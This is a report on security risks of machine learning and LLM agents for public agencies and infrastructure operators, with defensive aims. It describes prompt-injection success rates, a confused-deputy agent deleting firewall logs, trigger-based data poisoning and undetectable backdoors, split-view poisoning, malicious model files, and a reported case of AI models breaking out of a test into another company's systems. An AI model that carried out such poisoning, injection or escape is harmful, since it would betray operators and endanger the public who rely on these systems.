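When a language model can use software tools, David C of the NCSC suggests finding the worst outcome by assuming that the attacker has direct access to those tools. The operator can list what the model can do and ask what a hostile person would do with the same powers, without having to predict the wording of an attack.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that approves purchases and writes to suppliers. For convenience, its owner has given it broad access to the company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

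These agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Reversibility deserves particular attention because some mistakes can't be corrected. Staff can delete a bad draft and may be able to recover a mistaken payment, but a water company cannot undo the harm after people drink unsafe water.

Overall, the agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, partly because agents are hard to predict and may act differently even when given what looks like the same prompt. The agencies leave each organisation to judge which tasks are low-risk. They also explain how to approve "high stakes actions", by having a person and several agents all agree, which would hardly be necessary if everyone followed the main advice. They may expect some organisations to ignore it, or low-risk projects to grow. In either case, limiting agents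 to low-risk tasks is the safer starting point.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Residual risk depends on both how likely each attempt is to succeed and how many times an attacker can try. If each hostile message independently succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least one of n succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance that one message succeeds | At least one success in 100 messages | At least one success in 500 messages |
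|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 4.9% |

A model that resists 99% of hostile messages will almost certainly fail at least once against an attacker who sends 500. To keep the attacker's overall chance of success below 1%, the operator would need a model that fails less than once in about 50,000 messages. Testers would have to see the model resist roughly 150,000 attacks in a row to establish that with 95% confidence.

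Published defences fall far short of this standard. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, attackers had a 0.4% success rate against MELON. At that rate, an attacker making 500 independent attempts would have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but real ones are not. David C expects attackers to refine their messages as they go, which would make later attempts more likely to succeed. But if an attacker keeps sending similar messages, they may all fail for the same reason. In the extreme case, where a given message either always works or never does, 500 copies are no more likely to succeed than one. The operator may also notice the failed attempts and block the sender, or limit how many messages the system accepts.

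The 99.3% shows that a 1% failure rate is not small when an attacker can keep trying, but it is not a forecast for any real system. The choice of task also affects n. An outsider has far fewer chances to attack a model that reads only documents written by a few engineers than one that reads a public inbox, where anyone can write as often as they like.

### Drafting letters and dosing water

A hypothetical water company expects 500 hostile messages a year, each with an independent 1% chance of deceiving its language model. Whether the company should use the model depends on what the model can do.

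In one proposal, the model drafts replies to customers, and a clerk reads each draft before sending it. The company should expect about five manipulated drafts a year. If the clerk misses one in ten of them, about one bad letter goes out every two years, and the company can apologise and correct it. The company can reasonably accept this use of the model even though an attack will almost certainly succeed.

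The water company should first check that its model can only produce text, and that the text cannot leak secrets, as Copilot's answers did in EchoLeak. The company should give the model little beyond the letter being answered.

In the other proposal, the model reads fault reports from contractors and adjusts the amount of chlorine in the water. One successful attack could injure people, and the chance of at least one in a year is over 99%. If the company required an engineer to approve every change, and the engineer caught 19 out of 20 malicious ones, the chance that a given message gets through would fall to 0.05%. The chance that at least one of the 500 does would still be 22%, so the company should refuse this use.

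It could instead narrow the proposal so that the model summarises the fault reports and the engineer sets the dose from instrument readings. A manipulated summary could still mislead the engineer, so the readings have to come from a source the model cannot alter. The nine agencies recommend training staff to check a model's output against other sensors or their own senses. Fixed limits in the dosing controller would also help, because they work even when the model is deceived.

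When an operator approves a use of machine learning, it should also decide when to stop. The nine agencies ask operators to set thresholds for returning to a system without AI, for example if the model's results fall below the required standard. These thresholds are easier to agree on before staff depend on the model.

### The cost of refusing

The existing method also has residual risk. A generator without a predictive model still breaks down, and a tired engineer can misread a fault report. An operator that compares a model with perfection instead of with the existing method will refuse some uses that would have made the plant safer.

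Refusing to use machine learning may also leave defenders weaker. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) expects AI agents to become a "force multiplier" for cyber defenders. It issued this statement in July, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers. The statement encourages organisations to keep adopting AI, starting with lower-risk uses and giving agents more autonomy only as confidence grows. It contains no measurements of the benefit, but the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview helped Mozilla find in Firefox are one example.

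Mozilla got that benefit without putting a model in charge of any equipment. Much defensive work, such as searching code for flaws or reading logs, doesn't require that control either, so a water company can refuse to let a model dose its water and still use one to look for weaknesses in its software.

The choice is harder when a defence has to act quickly. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) lists a system that detects unusual behaviour and enforces its rules automatically, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Requiring a person to approve each action would give an intruder more time. Without that approval, an attacker might be able to get a healthy device disconnected by making it look suspicious. A hospital could reasonably let such a system isolate an office laptop, which is easy to reconnect, but require a person's approval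 before it cuts off equipment that is treating a patient.

Agencies can also be cautious out of habit. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), which draws on interviews with federal technologists, names a risk-averse culture as one of the things slowing adoption. Without support from their leaders, even talented staff may choose safer, more conventional approaches. That is probably a loss when the task is summarising public documents, but security agencies often recommend conventional approaches for tasks that involve physical safety.

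The financial cost of waiting to adopt AI may be smaller than vendors suggest. An S&P Global article on a 2026 survey of utilities and oil and gas companies reports that short-term returns from AI have been inconsistent, although these companies still plan ambitious investments.

### What agencies and operators use

The best public evidence on deployment is the US government's inventory of AI uses, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) compiles. Brookings reports that 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses for 2025, 69% more than the year before. Part of the rise came from changes in reporting. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* explains that NASA went from 18 uses to 425 mostly because it began to include research projects.

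Most of these uses are not yet part of an agency's routine work. Brookings found that nearly 60% of those with a stated stage were pilots or had not reached deployment. FedScoop reports that agencies had retired about 9% of all the uses. NASA told FedScoop that it keeps most of its AI systems in research because of the strict safety standards for human spaceflight.

The inventory leaves out the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. It also understates the use of everyday office tools, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify that they use certain common commercial products without listing each use, unless the use is high-impact. An OMB official said that more than three-quarters of the major agencies had given at least one well-known chatbot to 10,000 or more employees.

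Agencies classed 445 uses as high-impact, meaning that the system's output is the main basis for a consequential decision or action. The VA reported 215 of them. Agencies must provide information about testing, likely effects, monitoring and appeals for these uses. Brookings found that agencies had left out some of this information for more than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether anyone weighed the risks before deployment, though the safeguards may still exist.

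An agency can also avoid these duties by deciding that a system only advises. Brookings matched inventory entries across two years and found 32 uses that had lost their high-risk label, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. In more than half of these cases, the agency's reason was that the system was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for Brookings, told FedScoop that she considers this definition extremely narrow. A system can heavily influence a decision without formally making it, as with the control-room alarm tool.

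Much less is known about infrastructure companies. Utility Dive reports that electric utilities use machine learning to forecast demand and weather, manage vegetation, and run programmes that adjust customers' electricity use. Most of these are predictive tasks of the kind the nine agencies regard as typical. *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (Nozomi Networks, 2026) reports that 87.7% of respondents to a survey on AI for OT security were using, evaluating, piloting or planning it, but only 7.9% had deployed it for multiple purposes. Nozomi sells OT security products and co-sponsored the survey.

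Regulators have started asking for better information. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to report twice a year on their use of AI, with the first reports due within 60 days, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). In Connecticut, Attorney General William Tong and the state's Consumer Counsel have petitioned for a similar review. Tong said his office knows that utilities there use AI but that the extent is not public, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026). The petition asks for details of each system, including any used in metering or power-plant maintenance, and asks how closely people oversee it.

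## Checking training data, models and suppliers before acceptance

An operator that has decided to use machine learning can train a model, fine-tune someone else's or buy a finished product. In each case it uses material it did not make. It should check that material before training or purchase, because removing the effect of bad data from a trained model is expensive and unreliable, and nobody can recreate records that the developer never kept. A buyer also has more influence over a supplier before signing the contract.

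Two voluntary guidance documents cover most of these checks. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency (NSA) and five other agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, covers data. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, published in March 2026 by New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) and agencies from seven other countries, covers data, models and suppliers.

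### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

Researchers generally used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of a model's training data, such as 0.1%, to poison it. Larger models train on more text, so the attacker would have to plant more documents. This gave developers some reason to think that large models were safer from data poisoning than small ones.

Souly and colleagues, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in 2025 by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish. The aim was to make the models write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

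The attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250 at every model size. The team measured perplexity, roughly how unpredictable a piece of text is. A rise of 50 meant the text had noticeably deteriorated, and by the end of training the trigger caused rises of more than 200.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. At the standard training length of 20 tokens per parameter, the shares work out as follows:

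| | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 600 million | 13 billion |
| Training data | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
| Share that 250 documents represent | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Documents needed to reach 0.1% | about 7,100 | about 155,000 |

The same pattern held for fine-tuning. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

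The study does not show that an outsider could plant a dangerous behaviour in a commercial product. The planted behaviour was producing gibberish, which is harmless and easy to measure. A more complex behaviour, such as an agent misusing its tools in one particular situation, may take more documents. Souly and colleagues did not put their poisoned models through the safety training that developers normally apply before release, and they describe earlier evidence on whether backdoors survive that training as inconclusive. The largest model they trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters. The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to one attack on models of moderate size, but the study seriously weakens the idea that a large dataset makes poisoned documents harmless by diluting them.

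That casts doubt on one of the NSA's recommendations, published five months earlier. The agencies advise developers to add enough clean training data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. This would be a poor defence against a backdoor like the one Souly and colleagues studied, though it may still help against poison that lowers a model's general accuracy, which they did not study.

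### Recording where data came from

A provenance record shows who produced each piece of data, how they collected it and what anyone has done to it since. The NSA and its partners want developers to keep this record in a signed ledger that allows new entries but no changes to old ones. If an engineer permanently crops an image, the cropped version gets its own entry. Whoever makes a revision signs it. Developers should check the database's certificate at the start of each training run, and stop and audit the data if the check fails.

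The record is most useful after something has gone wrong. The vendor of the hypothetical fracture detector would need to know which clinic supplied each image to connect the missed fractures to one clinic. Without the record, a developer who discovers that a source was malicious can't tell which models were trained on that source's data.

Data can be bad even when its record is complete. The record can show that 4,000 photographs came from a certain contractor on a certain day, but not that the contractor labelled them honestly.

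### Protecting data from change

Many public image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the images separately. If an address has lapsed since the curator made the list, an attacker can buy it and put a different image there, which every later developer will download. This is called split-view poisoning, because the curator and the developer see different images at the same address. According to the NSA, an attacker can often buy enough addresses to poison a dataset effectively for about $1,000, and for as little as $60 for the COYO-700M dataset.

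The remedy is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that vendors also publish with patches. The curator calculates a hash for each image when adding it to the list, and the developer discards any download that does not match. Developers will lose some images that websites have merely resized, but the check will also reject any image substituted by an attacker who has bought a lapsed web address.

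Hashes do not help if the data was already bad when the curator recorded them. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its pages twice a month at predictable times, so an attacker can make malicious edits just before a snapshot, too late for volunteers to undo them. The snapshot would still match its hash. The NSA and its partners cite a research estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia in this way. Souly and colleagues estimate that this would amount to about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used training dataset, which is more than a thousand times the share that was enough to poison their largest model. Wikipedia could snapshot its pages in random order or hold edits back for review, but reviewers may miss subtle changes.

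Text and images scraped from the open web have no curator and no original version to compare them with. The agencies suggest accepting a caption for an image only if the same pair appears on many websites. They advise organisations that cannot check such data properly not to use it for now. Few organisations could check billions of web pages, and buying a finished model trained on them does not avoid the problem. The agencies warn that a model trained on compromised data is itself a danger.

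### Screening data before training

NCSC-NZ advises organisations to scan external data on an isolated system for malicious content and signs of poisoning, and to move it to internal systems only after it passes. The NSA recommends programs that look for statistical anomalies, and advises developers to clean the data again before every round of training or fine-tuning.

Poisoned documents are hard to filter out of a large language model's training data because there is so much of it. If documents average 1,680 tokens, the 260 billion tokens in the poisoning study's largest dataset amount to about 155 million documents. A filter that wrongly flagged one clean document in 1,000 would raise about 155,000 false alarms in a search for 250 poisoned documents. Removing 150 of those 250 would be enough, because the attack failed with 100. But an attacker who expected the filter could plant 1,000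 documents and write them in ordinary prose, which is harder to spot than gibberish. The NSA and its partners call filtering at this scale "a best-effort endeavor" and do not prescribe a method.

Screening is much more practical for an agency that fine-tunes a model on its own records. Two people could split 10,000 short examples and check every one in about two weeks, at a minute per example, though they might miss one that was cleverly mislabelled.

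Both sets of guidance also suggest training several models on different data and comparing them. If only one model's data is poisoned, the other models can outvote that model when the trigger appears. Comparing the models beforehand may not reveal the poisoning, because the testers do not know the trigger. Training several models also multiplies the cost, and NCSC-NZ accepts that this may be impractical for lower-risk systems.

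It is unclear how often attackers poison data in practice. NCSC-NZ says joint reporting on AI data security has confirmed that they already do, but the NSA's guidance on that subject describes attacks that researchers have shown to be feasible and names no victim.

### Verifying the model file

The evidence of malicious model files is firmer. NCSC-NZ cites 2025 research which found that people were still uploading such files to popular sharing platforms, where security checks failed to flag them. This shows that the threat is real, but NCSC-NZ does not name the platforms or say how many files the researchers found, so its account does not show how common the threat is.

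These attacks exploit serialisation, the step in which a program saves a model's weights and structure to a file. Some formats, including Python's widely used pickle format, can also store instructions that the computer carries out when it loads the file. An attacker adds malicious instructions and uploads the file under an attractive name, and the instructions run as soon as someone loads it. Scanners can miss instructions hidden in new ways, and an attacker can also put the same code in a setup script that comes with the model.

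A safer format stores only the weights, so the loading program has no instructions to carry out. NCSC-NZ says such formats rarely have significant disadvantages and recommends them wherever possible. Like a parameterised query, a weights-only format rules out a whole class of attack. Attackers can still hide pieces of malware among the weights, but they need another program to reassemble and run the malware. The format doesn't stop a backdoor in the model's behaviour, because the backdoor consists only of weights.

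A digital signature can establish that the file a buyer receives is the one the developer released. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free tool for signing models of any size or format. Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer developed it within the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The developer signs the model under a verified identity. The buyer then gives the tool the model, its signature and the identity of the expected signer, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes. The check fails if anyone has changed the file or if somebody else signed it.

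Google helped build the signing tool and, with its partners, brought the method to model-sharing sites. The sites include Google's Kaggle and NVIDIA's NGC catalogue, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). NVIDIA says in *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* that it has signed all its own models in that catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF lists Microsoft as a contributor to the work. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) describes tamper-proof records of the information that accompanies a model as a future step.

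Signing a model lets users verify that the model they are running is exactly the one its developers created (Google, 2025). It does not show that the model behaves well. If a developer unknowingly trained a model on 250 poisoned documents and then signed it, the buyer's check would still succeed. An attacker can also sign a malicious model under their own name, so the check protects only buyers who know which name to expect.

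If a contractor fine-tunes or compresses a signed model, the original signature no longer matches. The contractor has to sign the new version, and the buyer then has to trust both the contractor and the original signer. With a hosted model, the buyer never receives a file to check.

### Backdoors that testing cannot find

Even thorough testing may not cover the risks that a signature leaves open. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest supplier can defeat such tests if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

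They give the example of a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The company can then sell this service to applicants.

Their definition involves two programs. The first trains a model, h̃, and produces the key. The second takes the key and any input x, and returns an input x′ that is very close to x but gets the opposite answer from h̃. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish h̃ from a model h that an honest supplier would have trained. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which rules out searches that quickly become impractical as models get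 larger.

One of their proofs applies to any model, but it assumes that the buyer can only submit inputs and look at the answers. The supplier adds a component that checks whether the small details of an input contain a valid digital signature, and changes the answer if they do. The buyer would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which this model differs from the original. The proof assumes that nobody can do this efficiently, an assumption on which much of computer security already depends. A buyer who could examine the model's workings might notice the added component.

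Another proof covers buyers who also have the weights and the training data. The supplier uses the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the method starts from. To detect this, the buyer would have to solve a problem that experts believe has no efficient solution. The problem for one type of model involves lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, while for another it involves finding a small, tightly connected group hidden in a random network.

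This stronger proof covers only two fairly simple types of model, one that uses "random Fourier features" and a neural network with a single hidden layer. It does not show that backdoors are undetectable to a buyer who holds the weights of a modern deep network. For that buyer, Goldwasser and colleagues' conclusion that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard assumptions is too broad. The result is also not evidence of how many suppliers would plant a backdoor.

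Even so, the result means that passing a test cannot rule out a backdoor from a skilled and dishonest supplier, though it can rule out many accidental faults and clumsy backdoors. Certificates of robustness have the same limit, because a supplier could use this method to deliver a model that no efficient test can tell from a perfectly robust one, even though every input has an adversarial example. Goldwasser and colleagues advise anyone who uses an untrusted party's classifier to assume that it may contain a backdoor.

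They consider three responses that do not depend on finding the backdoor:

- The supplier could prove cryptographically that it followed the agreed training procedure, using random numbers that the buyer helped to choose. The proof takes considerably more computing than the training. It also suits only a buyer who can specify the procedure and needs nothing from the supplier but computing power, whereas most agencies are buying expertise.
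- The buyer could train the model a little further, but the backdoors based on digital signatures survive this.
- The buyer could add random noise to each input to drown out the attacker's small changes. This requires knowing how large those changes are, and a supplier who knows about the noise can make them larger.

In reply, Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that outsiders who poison the data cannot get the same protection from cryptography. They can influence the model only through labelled examples, from which the training process has to learn to recognise the trigger. If it can, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the process again and learn to recognise the trigger too. If the trigger is too hard to learn, the backdoor does not work for the attacker either.

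Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit this argument. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the secret rule was simple, but neither did better than chance when the rule was cryptographically hard.

This helps most after an attack, when investigators have collected examples of the trigger. A buyer inspecting a new model usually has no such examples. The argument also does not apply to a supplier who sets the weights directly or tampers with the random numbers, as in the loan example. A malicious supplier is therefore a greater threat to the buyer than someone who has only slipped documents into the supplier's data.

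### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a product. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of the minimum information an SBOM for an AI system should contain. It expands on an outline from June 2025, BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The list adds to the requirements for an ordinary SBOM, which CISA updated in July 2026 in its *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026).

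The elements fall into seven groups, which cover the SBOM itself, the whole system, its models, its datasets, its infrastructure, its security measures and its performance. Several would help an operator with problems that come up after purchase:

| Element | What the supplier records | How a buyer could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Model description | Known weaknesses, and the earlier model it came from | Find every system that may share a flaw in the same base model |
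| Model hash | The fingerprint of the weights or model file | Confirm which version is installed |
| Dataset provenance | Sources, collection methods, labelling and processing | Check whether a source now known to be bad was involved |
| System data flow | Connections between components and to outside services | See where data could enter or leave |
| Vulnerability referencing | A link to known vulnerabilities | Look for new reports before and after installation |

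An SBOM is limited by what the supplier knows. Its author's signature shows who wrote it and that nobody has changed it since, but the contents may still be wrong. An author without access to the model file can enter "unknown" for the hash. Some elements require only a link to the supplier's documentation, which may be vague. The working group considered including how far a system can act without human approval, which would help a buyer judge the damage an attack could cause, but decided not to make this a separate element.

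The working group says that an SBOM is not enough to improve security. Operators have to connect it to tools that compare its contents with vulnerability reports. This will work better for the software libraries in an AI system than for its models, because few flaws in models are listed publicly.

### Questioning the supplier

Since neither tests nor documents can exclude a deliberate backdoor, the buyer has to judge the supplier as well as the product. NCSC-NZ attaches a question for suppliers to each risk it describes, and recommends raising security early in the negotiations. A supplier can answer most of these questions with a reassuring phrase, so the buyer should ask for something it can check. Suppose a roads agency wants a model that finds cracks in photographs of bridges:

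| Question | Answer of little value | Answer the agency can check |
|---|---|---|
| Where did you get the training data? | "Reputable sources" | A list of datasets, with hashes and collection methods |
| How do you know nobody has tampered with it? | "We are not aware of any tampering" | The screening method, and how much deliberately planted poison it caught in a test |
| How do you know the saved model is sound? | "We scan it for viruses" | A signed file in a weights-only format |
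| Who else can see our data or change the model? | "Only trusted partners" | The names of subcontractors, where they store data, and what each can access |

The NSA and its partners suggest that buyers require a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free of known compromised data. This is a weak promise because of the word "known": a supplier that has never checked for compromised data can sign it truthfully. The certificate does let the buyer hold a named company responsible for the claim. The agencies also say that, ideally, developers of large general-purpose models should describe how they filter data and provide evidence that the filtering works. That would be more useful than the certificate.

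Large developers may refuse to disclose their training data, and a single roads agency is unlikely to persuade them. It could look for a smaller model with better records, since finding cracks in concrete does not require a model trained on most of the web. It could also accept the poorly documented model for a limited job, such as prioritising photographs for engineers who will look at all of them within the week. It should not use that model to choose which bridges to leave out of this year's inspections.

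## Limiting what a deceived model can do

An operator can check a model's data, its file and its supplier, and still end up with a model that an attacker can fool. Filters reduce the number of successful attacks, but persistent attackers get past them. Anthropic's own figures for Claude Opus 4.5, which Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) cite in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, show the effect of persistence. In tests of coding agents, prompt injection succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. (If the attempts had been independent, a hundred would have succeeded about 99% of the time, so the model evidently resisted some attacks however often the attacker tried.)

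A designer can instead assume that the model will sometimes do what an attacker wants, and use ordinary code outside the model to control which actions may go ahead. David C recommends this approach and calls such safeguards "deterministic" because the same request always gets the same answer. The code may have flaws, but engineers can read, test and patch it in the usual way.

Computer scientists have studied this kind of gatekeeper, called a "reference monitor", since the 1970s. Narisetty and colleagues explain that it must check every action, resist tampering, and be small enough for people to verify. A language model is too large for people to verify, so it makes a poor gatekeeper for another language model.

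### The confused deputy

A language model becomes a confused deputy when it uses its access on behalf of someone with fewer privileges. That person may be one of the organisation's own staff.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that installs patches on a company's devices and can write anywhere in their file systems. A malicious insider from outside the IT department asks it to apply a security patch everywhere and, "while you are at it", to clean up the firewall logs. The agent has permission to delete those logs, which the insider lacks, so it deletes them without the insider having to break into anything or hide any text.

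Either of two checks in ordinary code would have prevented this. The operating system could have let the agent write only to the folders where software is installed. This would apply least privilege, the principle of giving each component only the access its task needs. Alternatively, the system could have checked whether the person making the request, and not just the agent, was allowed to delete logs.

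David C repeats a rule from an online discussion between Baibhav Bista and Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection. When a model processes text from a party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A stranger cannot read a company's contracts, so a model reading a stranger's email should not be able to read them either. The rule closely resembles one that Kenneth Biba proposed for military computers in 1977, under which a program that reads untrustworthy data loses the right to change anything more trustworthy than that data.

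The rule is hard to follow in a system with a single model. An assistant that answers customers' emails needs their account records, but the sender of a forged email should not be able to see them. Designers therefore have one component read strangers' text and give the privileges to another.

### How CaMeL works

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published the best-known design of this kind, CaMeL, in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains CaMeL through an example in which a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell him that a meeting is at 3 pm.

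1. A "privileged" model receives the user's request but none of the chat messages. It writes a plan in the form of a short program, which reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends him the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program line by line. Only the interpreter can call the agent's tools.
3. To extract the address, the interpreter gives the chat messages to a "quarantined" model that has no tools. This model has to return an email address and nothing else. The interpreter stores the result as a variable.
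4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. Any value it calculates from a tagged value inherits the tags.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short piece of code that examines the tool, the values going into it and their tags. The policy allows or denies the call and gives a reason.

An attacker might post a message in the channel telling the agent to send the company's customer list to an outside address. The message may fool the quarantined model, but that model can only return an email address and cannot fetch the list or add a step to the program.

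That address could be the attacker's, in which case the program would reveal the meeting to the attacker. Separating the two models is therefore not enough without the tags. The address came from a channel where outsiders can post, so a policy against sending messages to addresses from untrusted sources would block the call.

The same policy would also block Bob's real address, because it came from the same channel. A policy can check where a value came from but not whether it is correct. The agent would have to ask the user to confirm the address, or look Bob up in the staff directory.

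*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reconstructs CaMeL's division of labour in a small formal language and proves that it has a property called noninterference, which roughly means that changing the untrusted data cannot change anything that is supposed to be independent of it. This is closer to the guarantee of a parameterised query than any filter comes. But the proof covers the formal language, not the software an agency would install, and the guarantee fails if someone has labelled the data wrongly.

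### CaMeL's costs and limits

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. None of the injected instructions that CaMeL is designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output text as the unprotected agent.

CaMeL can also be slow. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) estimates that the delay can exceed ten seconds when the quarantined model has to process ten emails. In internal tests, reusing stored plans for common requests and reading structured text with ordinary code cut the delay and the amount of text processed by up to half.

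The 77% applies to tasks in which the user's request mostly determines the steps. The tasks in *AgentDyn* (2026) are more open-ended, and an agent may find out what to do next only as it works. Narisetty and colleagues report that AgentDyn's tests of CaMeL and other designs revealed problems with assigning policies and with blocking legitimate work. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) explain that such designs need a clear specification of the agent's intended actions. That is hard to write when nobody knows the steps in advance. Attack success rates mean little without the number of tasks completed, because an agent that does nothing is perfectly secure.

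CaMeL can also leak information through side channels, which reveal a secret through the system's behaviour. For example, if a plan loads an outside web page once for each unpaid invoice, the page's owner can count the visits and learn the number of invoices, even though no invoice left the company. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's designers demonstrated two working side-channel leaks, one of which relies on triggering an error.

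Another limit is that CaMeL checks each tool call as it happens. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that wants its agent to resolve or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. The agent breaks this rule by leaving a ticket unhandled, so no single call violates it. Their extension, CaMeLoT, converts the plan into a map of every path the program could take, and a tool called a model checker searches the map for a path that breaks a rule. CaMeLoT can then reject a bad plan before the agent acts and give the privileged model feedback on what to fix. The map simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT will sometimes reject a safe plan. Rules that depend on actual values, such as who may read a particular file, can still be checked only when the program runs.

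### Simpler designs

Many systems do not need an agent that can write its own programs. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs, including CaMeL's. All six are meant to make it impossible for untrusted text to trigger a harmful action once the model has read it.

| Pattern | How it restricts the model | What injected text can still do |
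|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Change what goes into those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misjudged |
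| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads outside text and has no tools | Falsify the second model's answers |
| Code, then execute (CaMeL) | The model writes a program before the system touches outside data | Falsify values that the program handles, unless a policy blocks them |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps before the deletion |

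The recruitment system in David C's example, where an applicant hides an instruction in a CV, could use the map-reduce pattern. A separate model reads each CV and fills in a few fixed fields, such as years of experience. Ordinary code then ranks the applicants. A hidden instruction might change three years of experience to 15, but the applicant could have written 15 in the CV, and an interviewer can ask about it. The instruction cannot lower another applicant's score, because the model that reads it has no access to the other CVs.

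Such restrictions hamper other tasks more. The safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider for an agent that writes software reduces all outside code and documentation to a strictly formatted list of functions, with names limited to, say, 30 characters. The agent never sees the explanations and examples that a human programmer would read first.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, and recommend building agents for specific applications instead. Their reasoning is persuasive, but their ten case studies are design exercises without measured results. Some of the team also designed CaMeL.

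### Tests in 2026

Designs such as CaMeL require developers to rebuild their agents. FIDES, by researchers at Microsoft, also labels data by trustworthiness and confidentiality and checks the labels before an agent acts. Narisetty and colleagues point out that its deployed form treats data as trusted if somebody forgets to label it. A secure default would treat unlabelled data as untrusted.

Progent is easier to add to an existing agent. It checks the name and contents of each tool call against a list of rules. Ordinary code does the checking, but a language model writes the rules and can relax them as the agent learns more about its task.

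Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent three times on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using three of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. They also wrote an adaptive attack that disguised the malicious action as a routine, approved step, in the hope that the rule-writing model would allow it. The averages were as follows:

| | Banking | Workplace chat | Email and calendar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded without Progent | 19.0% | 58.3% | 0% |
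| Standard attacks that succeeded with Progent | 1.9% | 10.8% | 0% |
| Adaptive attacks that succeeded with Progent | 3.7% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Tasks completed under attack without Progent | 31.9% | 47.5% | 56.3% |
| Tasks completed under standard attack with Progent | 31.9% | 20.8% | 28.5% |

In banking tasks, Progent stopped nine-tenths of the standard attacks without reducing the agent's useful work. In email and calendar tasks, it halved the useful work and prevented no attacks, because the agent ignored the injected instructions even without it. Progent also increased the number of calls to language models about fifteenfold. An operator would need to measure how Progent affects both attacks and useful work on its own tasks before deciding whether to use it.

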